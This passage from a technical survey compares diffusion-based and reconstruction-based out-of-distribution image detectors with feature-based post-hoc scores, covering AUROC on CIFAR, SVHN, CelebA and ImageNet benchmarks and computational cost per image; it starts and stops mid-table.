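| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.870 | 0.724 | 0.717 | 0.724 | 0.748 | 0.582 |
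| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.963 | 0.969 | 0.866 | 0.919 | 0.780 | 0.800 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.872 | 0.941 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.328 | 0.872 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.897 | 0.838 | 0.817 | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.756 |

DUO has the best average, but DDPM-OOD, from 2022, comes third. It beats four of the six detectors built on other signals, although its lead over DiffPathV2 is negligible. DDPM-OOD is helped by LPIPS, an external perceptual metric, whereas DUO's own reconstruction error uses only squared pixel error and averages 0.704.

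The near-OOD pair of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is the most useful for comparing the detectors. With CIFAR-10 as ID, DUO and EigenScore reach 0.876 and 0.880, and no other detector in the table exceeds 0.618. The table omits Projection Regret, which reached 0.775 in its own paper. With CIFAR-100 as ID, even DUO reaches only 0.657, and DDPM-OOD's 0.462 is slightly worse than guessing.

The gap between DUO and EigenScore on these two pairs means little, because each test used only 500 ID and 500 OOD images, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.01 to 0.02. About two thirds of DUO's overall lead over EigenScore comes from the three pairs that use house numbers as the OOD images.

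The methods ranked differently in a further near-OOD test with TinyImageNet, another set of small photographs. DiffPath scored 0.993 with CIFAR-10 as ID and 0.995 with CIFAR-100, ahead of DUO's 0.952 and 0.855. Since DiffPath is close to chance on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it may be detecting a difference in how the TinyImageNet pictures were prepared rather than in their content, but the experiment is not enough to tell.

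### Why another comparison reverses the order

DiffPath's average over the 12 pairs depends heavily on one of them. It scored 0.328 with house numbers as ID and faces as OOD. Without that pair, its average would be 0.825, ahead of DDPM-OOD's 0.801 on the same 11 pairs. DiffPath used a model trained on faces throughout, so the OOD images in this pair came from the model's own training distribution. That may not explain the low score, because the GEPC paper reports 0.979 for DiffPath on the same pair, also with a model trained on faces.

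The disagreement extends to most of the detectors. The GEPC paper covers nine of the 12 pairs, leaving out those with CIFAR-100 as ID, and takes its figures for the other methods from earlier papers. The table gives averages over those nine pairs.

| Detector | DUO paper | GEPC paper |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.886 | 0.742 |
| GEPC | 0.856 | 0.908 |
| LMD | 0.816 | 0.868 |
| DiffPath | 0.813 | 0.918 |
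| SCOPED | 0.803 | 0.892 |

DDPM-OOD moves from first place to last, probably in part because of the network. In the GEPC paper, every diffusion detector in this table uses the same model, trained on faces, whatever the ID data. Reconstruction error then measures how well a model of faces can reconstruct an input, which is a poor measure of whether the input resembles the ID photographs. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, DDPM-OOD scored 0.390 in that setting and 0.944 in the DUO paper.

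But the network's training data cannot be the whole explanation. With faces as ID and house numbers as OOD, a model trained on faces is what DDPM-OOD requires, yet the GEPC paper reports only 0.636 for the method, compared with 0.992 in the DUO paper. Both papers list 350 network evaluations for it, so some other implementation detail must matter a great deal.

The newer detectors' published scores are also higher than the DUO paper suggests. GEPC's self-reported average is 0.908, and SCOPED's published average on those pairs is 0.892. For the DUO paper, Javid and colleagues ran rival detectors themselves, using official code where it existed. They largely followed the evaluation protocol of EigenScore, whose first author is also an author of DUO. Reconstruction methods did not always do well in these reruns either. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, LMD scored 0.992 in its original paper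 and 0.821 in the rerun. DDPM-OOD scored 0.979 with its original budget of about 5,050 evaluations and 0.944 with the reduced one, so its third place may slightly understate its performance.

### Giving every detector the same network

In May 2026, Rouzoumka and colleagues proposed a protocol that removes some of these differences. Every detector uses the same trained network, the same image preparation and the same test images, and the protocol counts each detector's network evaluations. It also matches the noise levels between types of diffusion model, which number them differently. For this it uses the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio,

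λ = log(a²/b²),

where a is the weight of the image and b the weight of the noise. At level 250 in the standard schedule, the weights are 0.724 and 0.690, so λ is about 0.10. A model that adds noise without shrinking the image reaches the same λ when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.690/0.724, or 0.95.

The tests covered 12 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10, house numbers or faces as ID. The OOD sets also included a collection of textures. For each pair, the tests used two types of diffusion model, improved diffusion and EDM, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on faces, for a total of four networks. Improved diffusion has numbered noise steps, while EDM has a continuous noise scale. The table gives the average AUROC. MSMA, a detector from 2021, records the size of the predicted noise at several noise levels and fits a density to the results on ID data.

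| Detector | CIFAR-10, improved | CIFAR-10, EDM | Faces, improved | Faces, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature snapshots | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| MSMA | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| DiffPath | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
| GEPC | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary. Changing only the type of network trained on CIFAR-10 reduces DiffPath's lead over GEPC from 0.162 to 0.018. An experiment with a single network could therefore make the two look nearly equal or far apart, depending on the network.

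DDPM-OOD again ranks last, even though its budget of 364 evaluations is the largest in the table and close to its budget in the DUO paper. Budget alone therefore cannot explain its drop from 0.817. Sharing one network treats the detectors equally in one sense, but it puts reconstruction at a disadvantage. For two of the three ID datasets, the network was trained on other data, so the premise that it reconstructs ID inputs well no longer holds. A detector that fits a density to ID measurements can adapt to this, whereas DDPM-OOD can only rescale its errors and still treats a low error as a sign that an input is ID.

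The feature snapshots in the top row are Rouzoumka and colleagues' own detector. It restores nothing. It adds weak noise to the image, runs the network once, and saves the activations of one block deep in the encoder and one late in the decoder. For each channel of a block it calculates the mean and standard deviation over the whole image, which gives a vector z of D numbers. The score of the block is

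S = (1/D) Σ_j (z_j − μ_j)² / v_j,

where μ_j and v_j are the mean and variance of the same number on ID data. The final score averages the two blocks. MaRS also divides squared deviations by their normal variance, but it applies this to reconstruction errors and takes correlations into account.

The blocks are also chosen using ID data. A good block gives features that differ between images but change little when the same image receives different noise. Weak noise helps because the variance it causes in the features is roughly proportional to the variance of the noise.

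The decoder block alone does almost as well, with averages from 0.886 to 0.919, and on one of the four networks it does slightly better than both blocks together. In theory, the best combination of the two is never worse than the decoder alone, provided the features are normally distributed and the score accounts for their correlations. A plain average does not account for them.

These results suggest that much of the information useful for detection is present in the network's features before it produces an image. However, the same group designed both the protocol and the detector that performed best under it. Rouzoumka and colleagues left out EigenScore and SCOPED because they could not obtain suitable reruns, and DUO is also missing from the comparison. The two strongest detectors in the 12-pair table have therefore not been compared with feature snapshots under the same conditions.

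## What detection costs in computation

Six of the diffusion detectors in the 12-pair comparison also have measured running times, and they differ far more in speed than in accuracy. Their average AUROCs range from 0.771 to 0.897, while the time to score one image ranges from 0.15 seconds to more than three minutes.

Training a reconstruction detector's second network takes a lot of computation, and it has to be repeated whenever the in-distribution data change. The network also takes up memory for as long as the detector runs. Scoring takes computation for every input, so with enough inputs it uses more in total than training.

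### Counting network evaluations

Suppose a detector makes K corrupted copies of an input and needs n network evaluations, on average, to restore each one. If one evaluation costs c, and one pass through a comparison network such as the one behind LPIPS costs c_d, a score costs

K · n · c + (K + 1) · c_d.

The comparison network processes the original once and each restored image once. Squared error requires no such network, so the second term is practically zero.

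In DDPM-OOD, K is 100. If each evaluation removes one level of noise, a restoration from level t takes t evaluations, and the whole set takes

10 + 20 + 30 + … + 1,000 = 50,500.

Generating 50 new images from pure noise would take about as much computation. The faster sampler that Graham and colleagues used covers ten noise levels per evaluation, which reduces the total to 5,050 evaluations, or an average of n = 50.5 per restoration.

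The same formula gives 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 evaluations for LMD and 32 × 1 = 32 for MAEDAY. DUO needs two evaluations for each of 32 directions at each of three noise levels, plus one for each of five one-step restorations, for a total of 2 × 32 × 3 + 5 = 197.

These counts are not directly comparable, because the computation per evaluation depends on the network and its input. The encoder of a masked autoencoder, for instance, processes only 49 of an image's 196 patches. Layers that handle each patch separately do a quarter of the usual work, and the number of comparisons between pairs of patches falls to a sixteenth. So 32 masked passes through the encoder take no more computation than eight full ones, although the smaller decoder still processes all 196 positions.

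SCOPED uses two ordinary evaluations and two Jacobian-vector products, each of which probes the Jacobian in one direction. Barkley and colleagues count a product as roughly one evaluation, which gives a total of four. They claim that SCOPED needs an order of magnitude fewer evaluations than competing methods. This is true for DDPM-OOD and LMD, but DiffPath uses only ten. A version of SCOPED with a single noise level halves the total, and in their tests it lowered the average AUROC only from 0.892 to 0.884.

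### Fewer restorations, from lower noise levels

Graham and colleagues measured how much accuracy DDPM-OOD loses when it restores fewer copies. Keeping every fourth starting level leaves 25 restorations, which take 1 + 5 + 9 + … + 97 = 1,225 evaluations. The AUROC falls by an average of 0.58 points out of 100 over the 15 pairs of datasets. Keeping every eighth level leaves 13 restorations and 637 evaluations, with an average loss of 1.49 points. This version still beat Density-of-States Estimation, the repaired likelihood method, on 13 of the 15 pairs, as many as the full version did.

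Cutting the computation by three quarters therefore lowers the AUROC by about half a point. Neighbouring noise levels probably give similar errors, so dropping some of them loses little information. The loss varies between datasets, however. With 13 restorations, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 photographs against house numbers falls only from 97.9 to 97.2, but against faces it falls from 68.5 to 63.9.

The table also includes versions that start from lower noise levels only. The last column averages the AUROC over the 15 pairs.

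| Highest starting level | Restorations | Evaluations | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5,050 | 79.5 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 1,225 | 78.9 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 637 | 78.0 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 343 | 76.4 |
| 600 | 12 | 342 | 77.8 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 196 | 73.0 |
| 400 | 10 | 190 | 77.0 |

With about 340 evaluations, starting no higher than level 600 gains 1.4 points over using the whole range. With about 190, starting no higher than level 400 gains 4 points.

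Restorations from low levels contribute more to detection per evaluation, partly because they need fewer evaluations. A restoration from level 100 takes 10, compared with 90 from level 900. On small images, low levels are also more informative, because above about level 700 the model mostly generates new images that have little to do with the input. In the full version, the 40 restorations from above level 600 account for 3,220 of the 5,050 evaluations, but leaving them out lowers the average AUROC by only 0.8 points, to 78.7.

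The best range of noise levels still depends on the OOD inputs. At about 340 evaluations, excluding levels above 600 lowers the score for CIFAR-10 against faces from 61.1 to 54.4, but raises the score for upside-down house numbers from 55.9 to 61.2. The best range also depends on image size, since higher levels become useful for larger images. A cut that works on 32×32 images may therefore not suit a full-size X-ray.

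### Work, latency and throughput

The number of evaluations measures the total work for each input, but not how long the operator waits. Latency is the time from receiving an input to producing its score, and throughput is the number of inputs the detector scores per second.

The three can diverge because a graphics processor (GPU) performs thousands of operations at once, and one small image rarely uses its full capacity. Processing a batch of images therefore often takes little longer than processing one. But evaluations can run in the same batch only if none depends on another's result.

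Javid and colleagues timed six detectors on one A100, a data-centre GPU, processing one image at a time. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their measurements by division and multiplication.

| Detector | Evaluations | Latency | Time per evaluation | GPU-hours per million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 s | 19.1 ms | 53,014 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 s | 1.4 ms | 2,633 |
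| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 s | 10.3 ms | 1,006 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 s | 29.0 ms | 81 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 s | 1.4 ms | 78 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 s | 9.4 ms | 42 |

The number of evaluations does not reliably predict latency. EigenScore performs 20 times as many as DDPM-OOD but takes only 2.6 times as long, and DUO performs about 20 times as many as DiffPath in the same time. DiffPath follows a path from the image towards noise, and each of its ten steps depends on the previous one. DUO's test directions are independent, so the GPU can process many of them in one batch. The code and networks also vary, which probably explains some of the differences in latency, so the table describes particular implementations.

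The 350 evaluations for DDPM-OOD are fewer than the original method uses. Barkley and colleagues list the same number in results they took from the DiffPath paper. It is close to the number used by the version with seven restorations above, which scored 3.1 points less than the full version. At 10.3 milliseconds per evaluation, the original number would take about 52 seconds per image, and 50,500 evaluations would take almost nine minutes.

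The steps within one restoration must run in sequence, but Graham and colleagues point out that restorations from different noise levels can run in parallel. This could cut the latency to nearly that of the longest restoration, whose 100 steps would take about one second at the same speed. That estimate optimistically assumes that the GPU can process up to 100 copies as quickly as one. The total work would still be 5,050 evaluations, so energy use would stay roughly the same.

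Graham and colleagues suggest that a wait of minutes for an alarm may be acceptable in medical imaging but is too long for a self-driving car.

### A million images a day

Suppose a service receives a million images a day and scores them one at a time. At 3.62 seconds per image, the reduced DDPM-OOD needs 1,006 GPU-hours a day, or at least 42 GPUs. DUO needs 78 GPU-hours, or four GPUs, and LMD needs more than 2,200 GPUs. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, DDPM-OOD costs about $2,000 a day and DUO about $160.

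Detectors with sequential steps leave most of the GPU idle when they score one image at a time, so the service could process many images together. DUO already fills its batches with altered copies of a single image, so it probably has less to gain. If every detector reached DUO's 1.4 milliseconds per evaluation, a million images would take roughly 4 GPU-hours with DiffPath, 6 with GEPC, 138 with DDPM-OOD and still 78 with DUO.

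On these assumptions, DDPM-OOD would take less than twice as long as DUO instead of 13 times as long, and DiffPath would take a twentieth as long instead of slightly longer. The estimate assumes that all the networks are the same size, and real batches may behave differently. Still, it shows why an operator should compare methods by latency for a service that answers immediately and by total computation for one that processes images in bulk.

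Batching different images also adds a delay, because the first image isn't processed until the last one arrives. At 11.6 images per second, a batch of 64 takes 5.5 seconds to fill. That delay would matter to a user waiting for a diagnosis, but not to a service that scores stored images overnight. Batching copies of one image, as DUO and MAEDAY do, avoids it.

Published speeds for the same method can differ by a factor of about 40. Yang and colleagues, who applied diffusion to features, measured 11 images per second for DDPM-OOD, while another reported latency of 3.62 seconds per image corresponds to 0.28 images per second. Batch size, hardware and the number of evaluations could all contribute to the difference, so speeds are hard to compare unless these are reported too.

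### Keeping up with a camera

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves a detector 33 milliseconds to process each frame. None of the six diffusion detectors is that fast on a single GPU. If successive frames go to different GPUs, GEPC needs five GPUs to keep up, DUO needs nine and the reduced DDPM-OOD needs 109.

Extra GPUs used in this way raise throughput but leave latency unchanged. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 8 metres in the 0.28 seconds DUO takes and 100 metres in the 3.62 seconds DDPM-OOD takes. If the operator can accept one score per second instead of 30, a single GPU is enough for DUO, though each alarm still comes 0.28 seconds after the frame.

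Real camera frames would also take more computation than the 32×32-pixel images in Javid and colleagues' main tests. A 256×256 image has 64 times as many pixels, so the convolutional layers of the same network would need about 64 times as many operations. Latency might rise by less, because a larger image uses the GPU more fully.

Masked autoencoders restore an image in a single pass rather than in sequential steps. Schwartz and colleagues measured 0.15 seconds per image for MAEDAY on an A100, running all 32 masks as one batch on images with 49 times as many pixels as a 32×32 image. PatchCore took 0.07 seconds per image, with 32 different images in each batch. Running both detectors would take about 0.22 seconds per image. With one normal image, their combined AUROC was 3.4 points higher than PatchCore's alone.

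MAEDAY would still miss the 33-millisecond limit, and using fewer masks to meet it would lower its accuracy.

The surveillance detector from Ristea and colleagues uses 0.8 billion arithmetic operations per frame and processed 1,655 frames per second on an Nvidia 3090, a consumer GPU. At that speed, one GPU could handle about 55 cameras recording at 30 frames per second, or 66 at 25.

Much of this speed comes from the network's small size, with three transformer blocks in the encoder and three in the main decoder. The network also saves time by processing whole frames. Many competing systems first run an object detector and then examine each object, and the detector limits their speed. Three such systems ran at 12 to 51 frames per second on the same GPU. The best object-based systems were more accurate, with an AUROC of 93.2 against 91.3 on the Avenue videos and 85.9 against 79.1 on ShanghaiTech.

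Ristea and colleagues also compared their network with MemAE, the autoencoder with a memory of normal codes. MemAE has 6 million parameters, twice as many as their network, but performs 69 times as many operations because it takes in 16 consecutive frames at once. It processed 35 frames per second. Another detector performed more operations per frame than MemAE, 84 billion against 55 billion, yet ran at 195 frames per second. Parameter and operation counts therefore can't replace measuring a network's speed.

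At 1,655 frames per second, the detector processes a frame every 0.6 milliseconds on average, but an alarm may take longer. The detector smooths its scores over time, and if the smoothing uses later frames, it has to wait for them. Waiting for five later frames would add 0.2 seconds at 25 frames per second, however fast the GPU is.

These speeds cannot be used to rank masked autoencoders and diffusion models together, because the tasks, GPUs, image sizes and batch sizes all differ.

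### Training, calibration and storage

Papers often give the length of training in epochs, or passes through the training data. Epochs do not convert directly into GPU-hours, but they do allow a rough comparison with the computation needed for scoring. Graham and colleagues trained each diffusion model for 300 epochs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the network processed about 15 million examples. By a common rule of thumb, calculating how to adjust the weights takes twice as much computation as evaluating the network, so training takes about as much computation as 45 million evaluations.

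With the original 5,050 evaluations per input, scoring 8,900 images would take as much computation as training the model. Matching the training computation would take about 129,000 images with 350 evaluations each, or about 228,000 with DUO's 197. A service that scores a million images a day would pass any of these totals within six hours. A clinic that scores 50 images a day with 350 evaluations each would need seven years to reach 129,000, so for the clinic the computation used in training matters more.

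Training takes more computation when each kind of data needs its own model. Graham and colleagues trained 12 models for their medical tests, one for each of six kinds of scan at each of two image sizes. DiffPath and SCOPED avoid this by using one diffusion model for several ID datasets. DUO needs a diffusion model trained on ID data, which Javid and colleagues call a limitation because such data may be scarce and training may take a lot of computation.

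The surveillance detector trains its main network for 100 epochs and its extra decoder for 40. ShanghaiTech has about 270,000 training frames, so the main network processes about 27 million examples, but each takes far less computation than in a large diffusion model. Zero-shot MAEDAY requires no training by its user. Schwartz and colleagues took about 100 seconds to fine-tune it on one normal image, which gained 1.5 points, while PatchCore took 4 seconds to prepare. The fine-tuned version is no slower at scoring because LoRA's corrections can be added to the original weights after training.

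Calibration is a smaller, one-off computation, but it takes longer when each score requires more computation. Calibrating the original DDPM-OOD on 500 ID images would take about 2.5 million evaluations, or seven hours at 10.3 milliseconds each. DUO also uses 500 images, plus four rotated or flipped copies of each, to choose its layer and noise levels. At five candidate levels and 64 evaluations per level, that makes 800,000 evaluations, or about 19 minutes at DUO's measured speed. The developer has to repeat the calibration after any change to the reconstructor or its noise levels.

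Storage is the easiest requirement to estimate. A parameter usually occupies four bytes, or two at reduced precision. At four bytes each, the surveillance network's 3 million parameters take about 12 megabytes, while the 320 million parameters of the largest model it was compared with take 1.3 gigabytes. The GPU also has to hold intermediate results for every image in a batch, so a batch of 64 needs roughly 64 times as much working memory for them as a single image. On a device with little memory, such as a camera, DUO would have to process its test directions in smaller groups, which would raise its latency.

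### Making each restoration cheaper

Using fewer noise levels reduces K in the formula for computation. The fast sampler in DDPM-OOD reduces n instead, and cuts computation tenfold without retraining.

Estimating the clean image in one step reduces n to 1. DUO computes its reconstruction error this way, with only five evaluations per image. It uses another 192 evaluations to measure feature sensitivity, which raises its average AUROC from 0.704 to 0.897. The reduced DDPM-OOD averages 0.817 with 350 evaluations, so on this benchmark, adding the sensitivity measurement was a better use of computation than running more restorations.

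DUO may not need all 197 evaluations. When Javid and colleagues varied the number of test directions and three other settings, the average AUROC stayed between 0.892 and 0.901. Halving the directions to 16 would reduce the number of evaluations to 101.

One-step estimates are blurry at high noise levels, so another option is to train a model specifically to produce a clean image in one or a few evaluations. Training often uses distillation, in which the model learns to reproduce the results of a slower diffusion model. The consistency model in Projection Regret, which needs only one evaluation, came within 0.2 points of an ordinary diffusion model on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with about a sixteenth of the computation.

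Graham and colleagues expected their method, DDPM-OOD, to benefit from faster sampling. With one evaluation per noise level, it would need 100 evaluations instead of 5,050. High noise levels would then require no more computation than low ones, so there would be less reason to leave them out. The developer would have to check that detection still works, because a model that produces convincing images in one step may reproduce the input less faithfully.

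A third way to reduce computation is to lower c by giving the network less to process. In latent diffusion, an autoencoder first compresses the image, and the diffusion model adds and removes noise in the compressed version. If compression divides each side by four, a two-dimensional image has 16 times fewer positions and a three-dimensional scan has 64 times fewer. A scan with 128 points along each side goes from about 2.1 million positions to about 33,000, and the computation in a convolutional layer of the same width falls in proportion.

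Compression offsets part of the reduction in computation because it adds one pass through the encoder. If the detector compares full images, it also has to run the decoder for every restoration. Comparing the compressed versions avoids this, but then any detail that the autoencoder discards cannot affect the score. For example, compression could remove a small lesion before the diffusion model processes the scan.

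Diffusion on features compresses the input much further. The detector from Yang and colleagues restores only 720 numbers from a single noise level, which lowers both K and c. At the speeds they measured, a million images would take about 17 minutes of GPU time, compared with 25 hours for DDPM-OOD.

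## Comparison with detectors that need no second network

To label an image, a deployed classifier computes a feature vector z, then one number per class (the logits l₁ to l_C), then probabilities. A post-hoc detector calculates its score from these numbers. This adds very little computation, so a second network is worth running only if it catches inputs that post-hoc scores miss.

### Scores from a single forward pass

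The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, p_c = exp(l_c) / Σ_j exp(l_j), and the maximum softmax score is

s = 1 − max_c p_c.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so this score ignores their overall size. The energy score takes it into account:

s = −log Σ_c exp(l_c).

If a classifier gives a familiar image the logits (9, 2, 1) and an unfamiliar one (4, −3, −4), the largest softmax probability is 0.999 for both. The energy scores are −9.0 and −4.0, so only the energy score marks the second image as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

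Mahalanobis distance uses the features. The developer calculates the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and the covariance Σ of the features within classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

s = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Without labels, the developer can fit one mean and one covariance to all the ID features together, but this may hide gaps between classes. For example, if two equally common classes are centred on −5 and +5 along a single feature, each with a variance of 1, an input at 0 scores 25 using the labels. Without them, the fitted mean is 0 and the variance is 26, so the same input scores 0, the lowest score possible, and is treated as completely familiar.

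A nearest-neighbour detector would flag that input without labels, because few or no training features lie near 0. Its score is

s = ‖z − z_(k)‖,

where z_(k) is the k-th closest of the stored training features. The storage can be substantial. ImageNet-1k, the standard set of 1,000 classes of everyday photographs, has about 1.28 million training images. At 768 numbers per image and four bytes per number, their features take 3.9 gigabytes. Comparing an input with all of them takes about a billion multiplications, or 6% of a pass through ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer. Mahalanobis distance with 1,000 classes takes about 1.4 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the pass.

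### MOOD and MOODv2

Predicting hidden patches can also serve purely as training for the features that a post-hoc detector uses. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, took this approach with MOOD, which is easy to mistake for a reconstruction detector like MAEDAY. They argue that a network trained only to classify can get by with a few patterns that distinguish the classes, whereas predicting hidden patches requires a fuller representation of the image. MOOD has four stages:

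1. Hide patches of images from ImageNet-21k, a collection with about 21,000 categories, and train a transformer to predict a code for each hidden patch.
2. Train the same transformer to classify ImageNet-21k, using its labels.
3. Train it to classify the ID dataset, using those labels too.
4. At test time, compute the features of the complete image and score them by Mahalanobis distance.

The last stage involves no masking or reconstruction. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, MOOD reached an AUROC of 98.3 out of 100, compared with 96.2 for the best earlier detector. The table shows what the training stages contribute, with the ID dataset named first. ImageNet-30 contains 30 classes of everyday photographs, and its column shows the average over seven OOD datasets.

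| Training | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden patches only | 62.9 | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Then ImageNet-21k labels | 90.0 | 62.0 | 98.2 |
| Then ID labels | 94.6 | 83.7 | 92.9 |
| Then both sets of labels | 99.4 | 98.3 | 98.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from training with labels, and the first row is close to chance, despite the paper's subtitle, *Masked Image Modeling is All You Need*. Pretraining a transformer by masked prediction instead of classification still raised the average AUROC from 86.7 to 97.0 with CIFAR-100 as ID, though only from 98.8 to 98.9 with ImageNet-30. Using energy as the score with the same network lowered the CIFAR-100 average to 90.8.

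In the follow-up, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MOODv2*, replaced Mahalanobis distance with ViM, a score that combines features and logits. ViM fits a flat surface to the ID features and measures the length r of the part of z that lies outside it. It then treats αr, where α is a scaling constant, as the logit of an extra "unknown" class:

s = exp(αr) / (Σ_c exp(l_c) + exp(αr)).

The length r is the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder applied to features, so the two families of detector overlap here. But computing r takes only a matrix multiplication and needs no network to reconstruct the image.

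With ImageNet-1k as ID, MOODv2 averaged 95.68 over four OOD datasets: 99.59 on iNaturalist (plants), 97.41 on OpenImage-O (varied photographs), 94.25 on Textures and 91.47 on ImageNet-O (images chosen to fool detectors). With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it wrongly accepted 1.8% of iNaturalist images but 40.8% of ImageNet-O images. Li and colleagues report a gain of 14.30 points over 81.38, the best score they obtained with a transformer pretrained by classification. All the networks in this comparison were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned with ImageNet-1k labels, so 95.68 is a result for supervised detection.

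### Later results on the same ImageNet test

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, used the same ID dataset and the same four OOD datasets. Their main question was whether likelihood, which fails on pixels, works on the features of a pretrained encoder. They trained a small diffusion model on ID feature vectors and followed the probability-flow equation from each vector z₀ to its noisy end point z₁. If f is the direction of the path, the log-likelihood is

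log p₀(z₀) = log p₁(z₁) + ∫₀¹ ∇·f(z_t, t) dt.

The first term is the log-density of the end point under the noise distribution. The integral corrects for how much the path stretches or squeezes the space around it. This detector does need a second network, but that network trains in about 12 minutes on a consumer GPU and scores 1,500 feature vectors per second.

Ding and colleagues classify ImageNet-O as near-OOD and the other three datasets as far-OOD. The table gives the AUROC for ImageNet-O and the average AUROC over the three far-OOD datasets. DINOv2 is a transformer trained without labels on 142 million images.

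| Encoder | Score | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Maximum softmax | 91.9 | 81.9 |
| Supervised ViT | Energy | 96.4 | 90.5 |
| Supervised ViT | Mahalanobis | 97.1 | 92.8 |
| Supervised ViT | ViM | 97.5 | 92.6 |
| Supervised ViT | Nearest neighbours | 93.7 | 88.9 |
| Supervised ViT | Likelihood | 96.5 | 91.4 |
| Supervised ViT | Likelihood given the predicted class | 97.4 | 93.2 |
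| DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 95.3 | 86.7 |
| DINOv2 | Likelihood | 95.6 | 86.0 |
| Masked autoencoder | Nearest neighbours | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| Masked autoencoder | Likelihood | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| MOODv2 | ViM | 97.1 | 91.5 |

Likelihood can therefore work well on features, but Mahalanobis distance and ViM perform about as well without a second network. The choice of encoder matters more than the choice of score. Every score performs poorly on the features of a masked autoencoder trained without labels, which agrees with the first row of MOOD's table.

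These results also cast doubt on the size of MOODv2's gain. Without masked training, ViM on the supervised transformer averages 96.23 over the four datasets, slightly above MOODv2. Li and colleagues reported only 77.65 for nominally the same network, pretraining data and score. They also reported 61.0 for a feature-only score on DINOv2, for which Ding and colleagues obtained 92.2. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2025 paper on pretrained encoders, gives 92.2 for nearest neighbours on DINOv2, with two of the same OOD datasets. Different network weights or fine-tuning may explain the low baselines. Either way, masked pretraining can produce good features for this test, but it isn't necessary.

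### Pixel reconstruction against large encoders

Neither of these ImageNet studies tested a detector that restores pixels. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares published results for such detectors with label-free Mahalanobis distance on an unchanged DINOv3 encoder, the successor to DINOv2. The table shows the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID, SVHN and CelebA as far-OOD, and CIFAR-100 as near-OOD.

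| Detector | Network evaluations | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| LMD | 10,000 | 99.2 | 55.7 | 60.4 |
| Mahalanobis, small DINOv3 | 1 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 86.4 |
| Mahalanobis, large DINOv3 | 1 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 |

DDPM-OOD can do better than its row shows, because that result again comes from a diffusion model trained on faces. But the gap on near-OOD images remains even against the best diffusion detectors. The next table combines CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results from several papers, so small differences mean little.

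| Detector | Outside training data | ID labels | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | Only for LPIPS | No | 61.8 | 46.2 |
| Projection Regret | Only for LPIPS | No | 77.5 | 57.7 |
| DUO | None | No | 87.6 | 65.7 |
| CLIP with negative texts | Captioned images | Class names | 91.8 | 84.2 |
| ReSCOPED on large DINOv3 | Large image collection | No | 96.9 | 94.3 |
| MOOD | ImageNet-21k with labels | Yes | 99.4 | 98.3 |

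The CLIP result comes from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026). CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and the detector compares each image with the names of the in-distribution classes and with texts about other things. Accuracy rises with the amount of outside data and labels, so the differences in the table reflect training resources as much as detection methods.

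ReSCOPED, from Barkley and colleagues, helps separate the two. It applies SCOPED's ratio of slope to curvature to the encoder's features, using a diffusion model with about 8 million parameters. The average AUROC results below are from a harder test, with 200 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and two near-OOD datasets.

| DINOv3 size | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70.7 | 61.4 |
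| Medium | 79.7 | 83.4 |
| Large | 88.7 | 88.2 |

Adding the diffusion model did not help with the large encoder, whereas switching from the small encoder to the large one raised the Mahalanobis score by 18 points. The table has no results for pixel reconstruction, so this test does not show how well that method would work on larger near-OOD images.

The pattern holds for text. On requests to a digital assistant, Mahalanobis distance reached 90.3 and ReSCOPED 90.0 with features from a four-billion-parameter language model. The model computes these features while it processes the prompt, so the detector can flag the request before the model generates an answer.

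### Medical images

The best evidence for reconstruction comes from medical images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) defines near-OOD images as those from classes in the same dataset that were left out of training, and far-OOD images as those from other datasets. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four ID datasets of blood cells, skin lesions, colon tissue and kidney cells.

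| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| G-ODIN, classifier | 57.5 | 85.3 |
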